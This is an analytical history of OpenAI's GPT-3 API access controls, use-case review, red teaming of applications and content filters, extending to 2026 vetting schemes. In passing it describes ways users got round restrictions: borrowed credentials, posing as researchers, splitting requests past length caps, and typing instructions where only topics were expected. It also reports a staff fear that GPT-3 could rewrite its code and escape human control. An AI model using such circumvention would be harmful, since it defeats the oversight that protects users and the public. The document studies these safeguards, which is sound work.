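# OpenAI's GPT-3 API, 2020–2022: access controls, use-case review and what they revealed about misuse

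## GPT-3, its API and the testing done before launch

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described it in a research paper in May 2020 and opened it to outside users on 11 June 2020. The company kept the model on its servers instead of releasing it for download, and outsiders used it through an application programming interface (API), which let them send text and get text back. OpenAI decided who had access, reviewed what they planned to build, supplied filters for the output and monitored use. In March 2022 it published an account of the misuse it had found. The two years in between are an early case of a company learning what people do with a general-purpose language model by letting them use it under supervision. They also bear on how far watching real use can replace deliberate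 attempts to break a system before release.

### Steering a model with text

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that change during training and store what the model has learned. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes it as ten times the size of any earlier model of its type.

GPT-3 was unusual both for its size and for how little a user had to do to set it a task. Earlier models generally needed fine-tuning, a further round of training on thousands of labelled examples, before they were much use for a particular task. GPT-3 could often manage with only a prompt, the text a user sends in. A prompt might contain only an instruction (zero-shot use), an instruction and one worked example (one-shot), or typically ten to a hundred examples (few-shot). GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, which limited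 how many examples would fit. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model continues the pattern in the prompt without any change to its parameters.

To get grammar corrections, for instance, Brown and colleagues typed a faulty sentence labelled as poor English, a corrected version labelled as good English, and then a new faulty sentence with the correction left blank for GPT-3 to fill in. GPT-3 changed "The patient was died" to "The patient died", but it also dropped "cheap" from a sentence about renting a house cheap, which changed the meaning.

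Only the prompt determines whether the model corrects grammar or writes scam emails, so its supplier cannot tell how customers will use it by inspecting the model alone.

### Access without the model

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters, or weights, can run it on their own machines, retrain it and share copies, and the company that made it cannot recall it. If the company offers the model through an API instead, it keeps the weights and can read requests, change the model and cut off customers.

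Outsiders use GPT-3 either as developers or as end users. Developers are people or firms with API access who build applications on GPT-3. End users type into those applications and usually have no agreement with OpenAI. If the study-aid company Quizlet, which joined the API's private trial, built a GPT-3 feature for students, Quizlet would be the developer and the students its end users. OpenAI could vet Quizlet, but for the students it would have to rely largely on whatever safeguards Quizlet put in place.

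### From GPT-2 to a commercial product

OpenAI had taken a different approach with GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, the year before. It used staged release, which is meant to give a company time to look for misuse of a small model before it publishes a bigger one. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. According to OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) puts the whole sequence, up to the full model with 1.5 billion parameters, at nine months.

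Within four to seven months of GPT-2's announcement, outsiders had replicated the model and made their versions public. OpenAI's methods were not new, the computing power was affordable, and cloud companies had an interest in making such models easy to train on their hardware. According to VentureBeat's report on the API launch, OpenAI eventually published the full model after concluding that there was "no strong evidence" of misuse. Some critics had called the original caution a publicity stunt, while others complained that it shut out scientists who could not afford to reproduce the work. Staged release could delay OpenAI's loss of control over GPT-2, but it gave the company no way to act afterwards.

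GPT-3's API began as an internal service for OpenAI's researchers in about January 2020, according to a staff member later interviewed under a pseudonym. Researchers had noticed that the company learned more about a large model when more colleagues tried it. The idea of commercializing the API soon followed. The same staff member mentioned an incentive to earn some money and the value of showing Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, that the company could do so.

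OpenAI (2020) announced the API on 11 June as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface that customers could try on virtually any task in English. It opened as a private beta, an unfinished version for invited users. VentureBeat reported that the first two months were free and that only "qualified customers" would be admitted. Companies that had piloted it included the forum site Reddit, the search company Algolia and Replika, which makes a companion chatbot. By 22 September, when OpenAI (2020) announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, it had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API.

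OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model:

- Revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large, and so expensive and difficult to run, that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used a downloaded copy. A hosted service would bring them within reach of smaller firms.
- An API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict what people would build, so it thought it "inherently safer" to start narrow and broaden access over time than to publish something whose access it could never adjust.

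OpenAI's launch post included the safety argument from the start. VentureBeat quoted the passage about misuse on the day of the launch, before OpenAI updated the post to its present form on 18 September 2020.

Only the last of these reasons is directly about safety, and it depends on the one before it. Control over an API prevents misuse only while people cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. They soon could with GPT-2, but GPT-3's size gave OpenAI much more time. By February 2022, the largest model from EleutherAI, a loose research collective trying to reproduce GPT-3 and release it freely, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

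### What OpenAI tested before launch

Most of what OpenAI published about its testing before June 2020 is in the GPT-3 paper. For bias, the launch post also refers readers to a model card, a short document that describes a model's characteristics and known limits.

Brown and colleagues analyzed misuse (here meaning use that breaks OpenAI's rules or is meant to cause harm) much as a conventional security assessment would. They asked what harmful applications were possible, who might attempt them, and what would make the attempt worthwhile. They counted any harmful activity that relies on written text as a possible misuse, and named misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and the cover stories con artists use to extract information.

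OpenAI monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud to see whether anyone was trying to misuse language models. It found plenty of talk about misuse after GPT-2 appeared in spring 2019, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments since then. The talk tended to follow press coverage. State-sponsored groups do not usually discuss their operations in the open, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about them and found no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2.

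Brown and colleagues also gave an economic reason to think the danger was not immediate. If a disinformation bot writes sensible posts 99% of the time and gibberish the other 1%, somebody still has to read every post before it goes out, which limits how far the operation can grow. They added that significant improvements in reliability could change this, and that they expected researchers to achieve them eventually.

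This was sensible work, but it tracked how people on those forums responded to GPT-2 and similar models, when they did not have GPT-3. Their lack of enthusiasm for those models is fairly weak evidence about what they would do with GPT-3, which OpenAI's own results suggested was considerably better.

Those results came from an experiment on whether people can spot machine-written news. The researchers took 25 headlines and their subtitles from newser.com and had models of various sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Each prompt also included three earlier news articles to set the genre, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to treat an opening line as a tweet and write replies to it. For each model, around 80 people in the United States read either the real article or the generated one under each headline. They rated it on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to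 "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so random guessing would score about 50%.

Some participants got articles from a deliberately bad model as an attention check, and they identified those correctly 86% of the time. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest ordinary model, which had 125 million parameters, 55% for one with 13 billion, and 52% for the full GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%). A second round used 12 longer Reuters stories and generated versions of about 500 words. Accuracy was again 52% for GPT-3, compared with 88% for the bad model. Accuracy was only 12% on one generated article, about a split in the United Methodist Church.

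Brown and colleagues called this ability "a concerning milestone", and the experiment supports the narrow claim that GPT-3 could pass for human over a few hundred words. They selected the outputs by program, which rules out hand-picking the best ones. But the test did not show whether the text could persuade anyone, or whether a propagandist could keep GPT-3 to a chosen message over hundreds of posts, which is closer to the concern in the threat analysis.

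The remaining tests concerned harm that the model might do without any ill intent from the user. To test for gender bias, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared how likely a male or a female word was to come next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. The average of the logarithm of P(female)/P(male) across all the occupations was −1.11. If these are natural logarithms, female words were typically about a third as probable as male ones. Adding "competent" to the prompts, as in "The competent detective was a", lowered the average to −2.14, which would make female words less than an eighth as probable. With "incompetent", the average was −1.15, close to the result for the neutral wording.

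For race and religion, the researchers generated 800 samples per prompt and looked at which words appeared near which groups. When they scored the words from negative to positive, "Black" ranked lowest in five of the seven models and "Asian" ranked highest in three. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. The method is crude, as they acknowledged. The prompts pushed the model to talk about race, and a passage about slavery will score as negative whatever attitude it expresses. They described the work as preliminary, and OpenAI's *Dario Amodei Press Statement*, issued for a later conference presentation of the paper, calls it "a first step".

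None of this is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. In their section on misuse, Brown and colleagues describe no session in which testers tried to get harmful text from GPT-3, and OpenAI describes none in its launch post. The paper's list of contributions does say that Gretchen Krueger "edited and red-teamed the policy sections of the paper", but this refers to work on the text, not tests of the model.

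The research paper and the product announcement record no organised adversarial test of the model, but one may have taken place. Staff had been using the model internally for months, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, piloted the API before launch. Some of that use may have been adversarial. A company would not necessarily describe such work in a research paper or a product announcement.

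### The dispute over launching

OpenAI staff were divided, although the evidence about who objected to what is mostly second-hand. The pseudonymous staff member described a research side that wanted as little attention as possible, partly because it worried about a race towards artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human abilities. The team held the GPT-3 paper back for some months and deliberately made it long and dull, and OpenAI published no blog post to go with it. The API undid this effort, because a commercial product needs publicity. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July 2020, when early users began posting what they had got it to do.

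In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao (2025) describes the disagreement as part of a wider quarrel between Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Hao's telling, Amodei's group took the risk that AI could devastate civilisation much more seriously than Altman did. The group also believed that Altman won people's agreement by telling them what they wanted to hear, and that it had discovered the misdirection too late. Elsewhere in the book, Hao applies this complaint to GPT-3's deployment, saying that dissenters thought they could influence the decision when Altman had already made it. Amodei and several colleagues then left and founded a rival company, Anthropic.

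According to SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI*, safety staff objected to the API because they were alarmed at how well GPT-3 wrote computer code. They feared that a program able to write effective code might rewrite its own and escape human control, but OpenAI went ahead with the API.

People involved dispute parts of Hao's account. The study guide cites a 2025 Mashable interview with Hao whose title refers to Altman's attempt to discredit the book. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has written that Hao is not a reliable source on Anthropic, though without naming an error in the story of the launch. Amodei's own account partly agrees with Hao's. The Decoder reports that Amodei left over lost trust in the leadership's sincerity, not technical disagreement, after finding that the people at the top made the key decisions, including those about releases, even though Amodei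 had led the GPT-3 project. That fits the complaint about Altman's conduct but gives less support to the idea that a dispute over self-rewriting code drove the split.

OpenAI's published tests on misuse and bias all concerned ordinary prose, so they could not have settled the worry about code, if safety staff did raise it. VentureBeat's launch-day report already listed code completion among the API's capabilities.

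## The waitlist and the review of applications

OpenAI launched GPT-3 with little adversarial testing on record, so it relied heavily on choosing who could use the model and what they could build with it. Developers needed OpenAI's approval to get an account and again before opening an application to the public.

### Getting an account

During the private beta, anyone who wanted to use the API had to request access and wait. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform and more than 300 applications were using GPT-3.

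An account holder could work in the Playground, a web page with a text box and a few settings, or send requests to the API from a program. OpenAI did not review these private experiments in advance.

Vetting account holders is of limited use when they can share their access. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, used a borrowed beta-testing credential to build a chatbot that OpenAI later cut off. Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate, had a PhD student run the prompts for a blog of machine-written posts. The researcher Toby Shevlane interviewed people about the API, and one of them, under the pseudonym Alexis, described a simpler method. Alexis thought it would not be hard to pose as a researcher studying fake news and "secretly run like a fake news factory on the side", using the same account for both.

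OpenAI also set a quota on how much text each account could process, and developers had to apply to raise it. Price alone would hardly have deterred spammers. According to OpenAI's review form, $100 would buy just under 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, or just under 17 million from curie, a smaller one. By February 2022, davinci's price had fallen from about $60 per million tokens to $20.

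Quotas also helped protect the model from being copied. A competitor can train its own model on another model's output, and this works better if the competitor can also see the probability the other model assigned to each possible next token. By default, OpenAI showed developers only the five most likely tokens, which Shevlane interprets as a defence against such copying. A staff member called Robin told Shevlane that copying would only be a concern among OpenAI's very largest customers, and that nobody could do it with free access or a few hundred dollars.

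### When an application went live

Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. In *Exploring GPT-3*, an unofficial guide published by Packt, Tingiris (2021) advised them to read OpenAI's guidelines before investing much time, because OpenAI decided each case individually and the only way to be sure of the answer was to apply.

According to *Going live*, the section on launching in Packt's guide, OpenAI counted an application as live if it served the API's output to more than five people. Colleagues counted towards the five, so even a private trial with six testers needed approval. If a developer launched without approval, OpenAI could revoke their key immediately and without warning, and might block the account permanently.

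OpenAI's staff interpreted the rule broadly. On the company's developer forum, a user posting as Cents asked whether the rule covered a program that formatted documents without any direct user interaction, and other developers added their own cases. One wanted to use only the API's search function, which generated no text. Another planned to have GPT-3 work out which musicians a public comment was about, look up their names in a database and then discard GPT-3's output. Staff told both to apply.

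The rule was based on how many people an application served, regardless of how much text it produced. That made sense if the main danger was a developer giving strangers access to GPT-3. It did much less to stop the lone con artist or propagandist described in the GPT-3 paper's threat analysis, who could generate text from a personal account and had no application to submit. OpenAI relied on the waitlist, the quota and whatever its monitoring detected to limit that person.

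### The review form

On its Pre-Launch Review form, OpenAI asked applicants for their contact details, LinkedIn profile, company and website, and had them confirm they had read the use-case guidelines. Applicants then described their app, picked its main use from a list and ticked the API features it used. They also had to answer questions about their growth plans, according to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*.

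In the security part of the form, applicants stated how much text an end user could enter, how much the model could return, who the users would be and the terms of any free trial. They also listed their precautions. OpenAI suggested measures such as limits on how often someone could send requests, prompts with a narrow scope, content filters, human reviewers and a notice that AI had written the text.

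Applicants also had to link to a video, no longer than two minutes per feature, that showed the application running on several inputs. At least one input had to be irrelevant or inappropriate. This was the closest OpenAI came to requiring an adversarial test of every applicant. It was a weak test because developers chose the bad input themselves and could refilm until the result looked acceptable. Still, it made them try at least once to misuse their own product, which gave them a chance to notice if, for example, a restaurant-booking assistant would write a phishing email on request.

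OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or "in some cases a turndown". Its staff could plausibly review each application by hand at that stage, since 300 applications went live in nine months, or about 33 a month. OpenAI must have handled more submissions than that, because it rejected some and asked for changes to others. One participant in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum thread from October 2022, recalled "long delays for the approval".

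A developer, jkane, asked in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples* whether anyone had published a successful application, and whether OpenAI cared how original or compelling an idea was. An OpenAI employee answered that the review was primarily about safety and that a high-level summary of the system would be enough. The employee added that OpenAI wanted people to get approved, and tried to give feedback when it refused an application so that developers could amend their products.

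Another developer in the thread had noticed a possible way round OpenAI's restrictions on applications that summarised text. An application could let users upload a document, then use the API's question-answering function to ask for a summary of it. The developer could not tell whether a reviewer would count this as summarising, or whether reviewers usually approved borderline cases like it.

### Five questions and a rulebook

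In the FAQ it updated on 18 September 2020, OpenAI gave five examples of what its reviewers asked:

1. Is this a use that OpenAI currently supports?
2. How open-ended is the application?
3. How risky is it?
4. How does the developer plan to deal with potential misuse?
5. Who are the end users?

The guidelines sorted uses into those that OpenAI would almost always approve, those it judged case by case and those it did not allow. OpenAI's definition of safety, as quoted by Tingiris, covers psychological and social harm as well as physical harm, and includes distress and misinformation among its examples.

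In another forum thread, *Questions on Usage Guidelines*, a developer quoted rules that disallowed applications including payday lending, gambling, multi-level marketing, weapons development, cybercrime, deepfakes, spam, plagiarism and academic dishonesty. Shevlane's summary adds political and adult applications, deceptive ones, targeted advertising, and anything that posted to social media or news sites. OpenAI also ruled out applications that dealt with people in high-stakes settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. This may have been somewhat negotiable. In *Safety guidance*, a thread about a chatbot for children, a participant had read in OpenAI's documentation that the company was interested in exploring risky uses if experts in the field took part.

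In November 2021 OpenAI added content rules, which applied to the text itself whatever the application was for. They prohibited nine categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political influence, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI (2021) explained that it had banned even acceptable uses of adult material because its system could not yet reliably tell them from harmful ones, and that it intended to allow some of them as the system improved.

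Of the five questions, the one about open-endedness mattered most. OpenAI called it a key factor, and defined an open-ended application as one that lets people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts without friction. A reviewer who approves a tool for writing product descriptions knows roughly what it will produce. If users can type any prompt, the reviewer is in effect approving everything GPT-3 can do, for people OpenAI doesn't know. Shevlane similarly argues that an application that simply passes text between its users and GPT-3 would circumvent the API's other controls.

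The developer in *Questions on Usage Guidelines* concluded that users could type a topic such as "artificial intelligence" into a box, and the application would add the rest of the prompt, but they could not type a full instruction such as "Write a title for a blog post about artificial intelligence." This restriction narrows what an ordinary user will get, but it does not fully confine the model, because a determined user can type an instruction in place of the topic. OpenAI's list of constraints that make an application safer therefore also included having a person in the loop, restricting who could use the application, filtering and processing the output, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, and active monitoring.

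### Two applications compared

GPT Answers, the question-answering tool that developers build in Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, and Shevlane's hypothetical wrapper are at opposite ends of the range. GPT Answers can only reply with answers that the developer has supplied in a file, while the wrapper gives users the full model. The first two rows below come from the guide and Shevlane. The others are a reasonable guess at what a reviewer would have concluded.

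| Question | GPT Answers | Open chat wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Supported use? | Yes. By the guide's reading of the rules, it is "Almost-always approvable" | No. OpenAI would not approve an application this open-ended |
| How open-ended? | Barely. Users can ask anything, but the answers come from the file | Completely. Users choose both the task and the wording |
| How risky? | It depends on the file. Opening hours are harmless, but drug doses are not | As risky as GPT-3 itself, including scam emails and bad medical advice |
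| Plan for misuse? | Refuse questions that the file does not cover, and check the file | Filters, log-ins and monitoring, all of which have to cope with any request at all |
| End users? | Probably a company's customers or staff | Anyone with the link, including people still on OpenAI's waitlist |

The video would quickly show the difference between the two. If someone asked for a fake charity appeal, GPT Answers should find nothing relevant in its file and decline, while the wrapper would probably start writing one.

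GPT Answers could still do harm if a dishonest developer filled the file with false claims. But a person would have written those claims and GPT-3 would have added little, so OpenAI had good reason to worry less about it. The guide warns that approval was still not guaranteed and recommends that developers also work through OpenAI's safety advice.

Most proposals fell between the two, and OpenAI could approve them, refuse them or ask for changes. Shevlane gives the example of staff asking a developer to require users to log in. A log-in lets the developer trace abuse to an account and close that account, though it doesn't change the text the model generates.

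### Staff red teaming of applications

OpenAI could test an application itself instead of relying on the developer's account or video of how it behaved. Robin told Shevlane that people from policy, safety and other teams met regularly within OpenAI to discuss problems with the API. Sometimes someone at the meeting wanted to try an application, so OpenAI would get a few test usernames from its developer and use it. Robin called this red teaming.

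This was a much better test than the video because the person attempting the misuse had no stake in the product passing. It was also right to test the product itself, since adding a filter, a fixed prompt and a log-in page can make the same model much safer to use or make little difference.

Shevlane describes red-teaming as one of several things OpenAI staff might do when they followed up on a running application to see whether it still complied. Robin did not say how many applications were tested or list what staff found. So there is good evidence that OpenAI red-teamed some applications, but not that it red-teamed all of them or used a standard set of attacks.

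Staff checked some things automatically. For instance, if OpenAI had approved an application on condition that it began every request with a certain prompt, software could verify that it did. OpenAI also tried to make safe choices the easy ones. Cameron, another of Shevlane's interviewees, described a working assumption that developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and would adopt safety tools if these also helped them build their products. This seems fair for most start-ups, but the approach doesn't help against developers with bad intentions, and testing by staff would matter most for them.

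### Project December

Rohrer built his chatbot service, Project December, in the summer of 2020, and it had been running for about a year when OpenAI acted against it. Visitors to his website could chat with ready-made characters or design their own. The original character, Samantha, was named after the AI assistant in the film *Her*. According to the news site Futurism, Rohrer programmed it to be as friendly, warm and curious as possible. One man used the service to make a chatbot that simulated his dead fiancée as closely as he could manage.

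Futurism reports that OpenAI then told Rohrer to either dilute the project to prevent possible misuse or shut it down. On 1 September 2021 he posted a screenshot of OpenAI's email on Twitter, which the broadcaster NDTV reported. Rohrer called the email "Samantha's death sentence" and said he had never dealt with "such a group of unimaginative, uncurious people". He also posted a conversation in which he broke the news to Samantha.

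His anger is understandable. People used the service for something that mattered to them, and much of its appeal was that they could design a character and talk with it about anything. A restricted version might have met OpenAI's rules but lost that appeal.

OpenAI disallowed open-ended chatbots, as a reply in *Safety guidance* confirms. OpenAI staff explained why in a forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, by quoting the documentation on risk. A chatbot might give someone the wrong answer about a medical emergency, encourage self-harm or gambling, repeat racist ideas or incite violence. OpenAI therefore limited chatbots to those with a clear business purpose or value to the user. Project December let users, some of whom were grieving, create characters and talk to them about whatever they liked.

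The Next Web (2021) published a defence of OpenAI on different grounds. Its writer thought that hype about GPT-3's abilities had become dangerous, and did not think OpenAI was incurious for declining to support "yet another silly little snake oil project". This argument concerns the quality of Project December, but OpenAI's staff had said that judging quality was not the main purpose of the review.

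OpenAI's decision was sound by the company's own criteria. Project December was about as open-ended as an application could be, and its users included vulnerable people. The delay is harder to defend, because OpenAI described its review as mandatory in September 2020, when the service was already open to the public, yet the service kept running for most of another year.

### Rules that changed during development

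Like Rohrer, the developer who started *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* lost a product to the rules. OpenAI had just disallowed the team's application halfway through development, and the developer complained that the rule changes seemed arbitrary and made it risky to build on GPT-3.

The reply about risks did not satisfy one developer, who pointed out that a game character is unlikely to mislead anybody about anything that matters, and suspected that OpenAI had banned "non-platonic" conversation to avoid bad publicity. Another developer sided with OpenAI after testing a general-knowledge chatbot that their team had built without content filters. The chatbot gave good advice about visiting Hawaii, but when the team asked whether it was racist to use a particular racist word, it repeatedly answered that it was not.

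OpenAI's records support the complaint that the rules kept changing. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) has nine entries between February 2021 and November 2022. Several record little more than rewording or reorganisation. But on 26 February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts, which would have ruled out any that developers were already building. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case category, and in August it updated the rules to address code generation.

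OpenAI had warned in its FAQ that it would keep refining the categories. It had a good reason to do so, since one of its arguments for an API was that it could respond to what it learned. But early developers were investing time and money under rules that OpenAI could change at will, and the warning did little to reduce that risk.

### From approval to registration to neither

OpenAI removed most of this system in about a year. On 18 November 2021 it ended the waitlist, so anyone in a supported country could sign up and start experimenting immediately. It said progress on safety had made this possible, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter, and its ability to review applications and monitor for misuse. OpenAI still reviewed applications before launch.

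In March 2022 OpenAI reorganised its rules around what it now called App Review, and at some point it replaced the long form with a simpler one. From 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait after submitting the form and could launch immediately, provided they complied with OpenAI's policies.

On the registration form from this period, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes, which it said didn't need to be polished. The recording had to show what the application did, which parts of the API it used, who it was for and any notable safety features. OpenAI no longer asked to see an inappropriate input, but it required developers to send an identifier for each end user with their requests, which would help it trace abuse after launch.

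In *New Open AI App Review Process*, some developers welcomed the speed, but one worried about spending months on a product and learning only after release that they had misunderstood the rules. The old review had given developers an answer before they launched.

The new arrangement lasted just over two weeks. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, its own open-ended chatbot.

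### What the approval rate shows

In March 2023, TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported the end of the review as if it were new. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company felt comfortable with the change because "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process" and because its monitoring had improved significantly over the past year. OpenAI would now identify problem applications from their traffic and investigate them.

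That argument is reasonable, because if reviewers approve nearly everything, most developers wait needlessly and staff time might do more good elsewhere. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to end the waitlist. TechCrunch noted that the company was under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and that an automated system would let it approve more developers.

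However, the approval rate is almost useless for judging how well the review detected dangerous applications. Suppose 1,000 developers apply and 20 have built something harmful. If reviewers turn down 50, the approval rate is 95% whether those 50 include all of the harmful applications or none. To measure the review's accuracy, one would need to know how many approved applications later caused trouble and how many rejected ones would have, and the spokesperson's statement includes neither figure.

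A high approval rate could be a sign that the review was working. Developers could read the guidelines before applying, and many with a disallowed idea presumably never applied. OpenAI also gave feedback on refusals and asked for changes, so some of the products it approved must have been safer than the versions it first saw. An approval rate cannot measure these effects, which disappear when the review ends.

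The review may also have missed a good deal of misuse because reviewers mostly judged developers' plans, and end users often do things the developer never planned. OpenAI's monitoring found that some players of the game AI Dungeon were using it to generate sexual stories about children. Reviewers would have been unlikely to predict that from a form and a two-minute video. If most misuse came from users in this way, OpenAI was right to put more effort into monitoring traffic, though for a better reason than the one its spokesperson gave.

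### Vetting returns for the most capable models

OpenAI never entirely stopped restricting access, and in 2025 it began to check customers again. In April it introduced Verified Organization, a process that Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes as a way to unlock advanced models. To be verified, organisations needed a government-issued ID from a supported country.

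OpenAI has since expanded its checks. According to its help page *API Organization Verification*, current in late 2026, customers may have to verify their business, their identity or both before they can use certain products and models. A business may need to supply its registered name and address, a tax or registration number and official documents. A person needs a physical passport, driving licence or similar ID, and sometimes a selfie. Nobody can manually override the result. Customers who fail keep their existing access, so verification is much less restrictive than the old waitlist, which kept people out completely.

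A more demanding scheme began on 5 February 2026 with a pilot for cybersecurity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company often cannot tell from a request whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code may want to fix them or exploit them. Refusing such requests obstructs honest security work, but helping everyone also helps criminals, so OpenAI decided to find out more about the person asking.

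By April OpenAI was planning to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, alongside GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. For customers in the Blue tier, OpenAI makes some of its models less likely to refuse defensive work such as analysing malware or checking a patch. The Red tier gives access to specialised models for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's instructions for applicants.

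According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations may have to pass a separate business verification before OpenAI decides whether they are eligible and suitable. Approval for Red still does not include the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding exploitable vulnerabilities and helping to fix them. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first because of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

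Unlike the 2020 review, Daybreak allows no outside end users. In 2020 OpenAI asked developers who their end users would be, then had to trust the developers to control them. Organisations approved under Daybreak may use it only for their own security work, and may not build it into a product, resell it or pass customers' requests through it. This prevents a repeat of Project December, whose visitors reached GPT-3 without OpenAI knowing who they were. It also stops start-ups from building products on the model, which is what made the API valuable to them. That restriction is tolerable only because OpenAI leaves its ordinary models open to them with standard safeguards.

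In biology, OpenAI vets both the customer and the use. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, for selected institutions. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the institutions had to be working to improve human health, conducting legitimate research and maintaining strong security. Scientists had been warning that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A member of OpenAI's staff reviews each submission, according to the model's application page, *Request access*.

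OpenAI runs a separate scheme for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show who they are, that they have authority to apply and that the research fits their institution's mission. They may use the service only for the activities in their approved application. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access, and they agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

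## Length limits and content filters

OpenAI's reviewers had to approve an application before they knew what its users would type, so the company also controlled the text itself. It capped the length of inputs and outputs, limited the rate of requests, and gave developers a classifier for checking GPT-3's output.

### Caps on length and speed

OpenAI first treated long text as the main danger. People running earlier influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI set maximum output lengths, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The concern made sense in 2020 because a language model saves a propagandist more work on an article than on a one-line comment, and Brown and colleagues had just found that people could hardly tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones.

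A length cap applies to each request separately, so someone who wants a 1,000-word article from an application that returns at most 250 words can ask for it in four parts. Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer can send in a given period, make this slower. OpenAI meant them to curb spam and misleading content, and found that they also helped customers control their spending.

Input caps could be tight. A developer in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted a rule under which OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers that accepted no more than a paragraph, or 150 tokens. The developer asked whether the limit applied to everything a user submitted or only to each API request. After reading the replies, the developer thought OpenAI might approve an application that split a 600-token text into four requests. If so, users could summarise much longer texts than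 the rule suggested, and the cap mostly inconvenienced the programmer.

OpenAI later ran a pilot with a small number of customers to find out when it could safely allow long-form generation. It found that output restrictions "had little effect on policy violations" and came to believe that the greater risk might be short content that amplifies misleading material or increases engagement with it. A campaign can use hundreds of brief replies to make a false story look popular, and no plausible length cap would prevent that. Much of what OpenAI prohibited is also short by nature, such as a one-sentence threat.

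The pilot is weak evidence, however. OpenAI did not publish the number of customers, the lengths it compared or the rate of violations. The few customers involved worked closely with OpenAI and were probably not running propaganda campaigns, so the result is better evidence for relaxing the caps for similar businesses than for what a propagandist would do with longer output. The pilot covered long-form writing, so it also could not confirm OpenAI's stated belief that short content was worse.

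OpenAI's rules had always covered more than length. In February 2021, a year before it published this change of mind, OpenAI had ruled out generators of tweets and Instagram posts. It simplified its rules on copywriting and article writing in January 2022, according to its changelog, but the line between acceptable and unacceptable long text remained hard to follow. In *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, a developer noted that under the updated rules OpenAI encouraged article-writing tools, with restrictions, but disapproved of tools that wrote a significant portion of a video's script. The developer asked what the difference was.

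### The first content filter

OpenAI's first content filter was itself a language model, which developers could call through the same API. Sample code in two forum threads, *Content-Filter JS code* and *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, shows how it worked:

1. The developer's program took a piece of text and sent it to the filter, with a special marker in front and the word "Label:" on a new line at the end.
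2. The filter predicted the one token that should come next. This was normally 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe.
3. Along with the label, the filter returned the logarithm of the probability it had given to each of the likeliest tokens.
4. If the label was 2, the program compared its log probability with a threshold of −0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. The label stood if the filter was at least that confident.
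5. If the filter was less confident, the program switched to whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable. If it had no probability for either, it kept the 2. It also treated any answer other than the three labels as unsafe.

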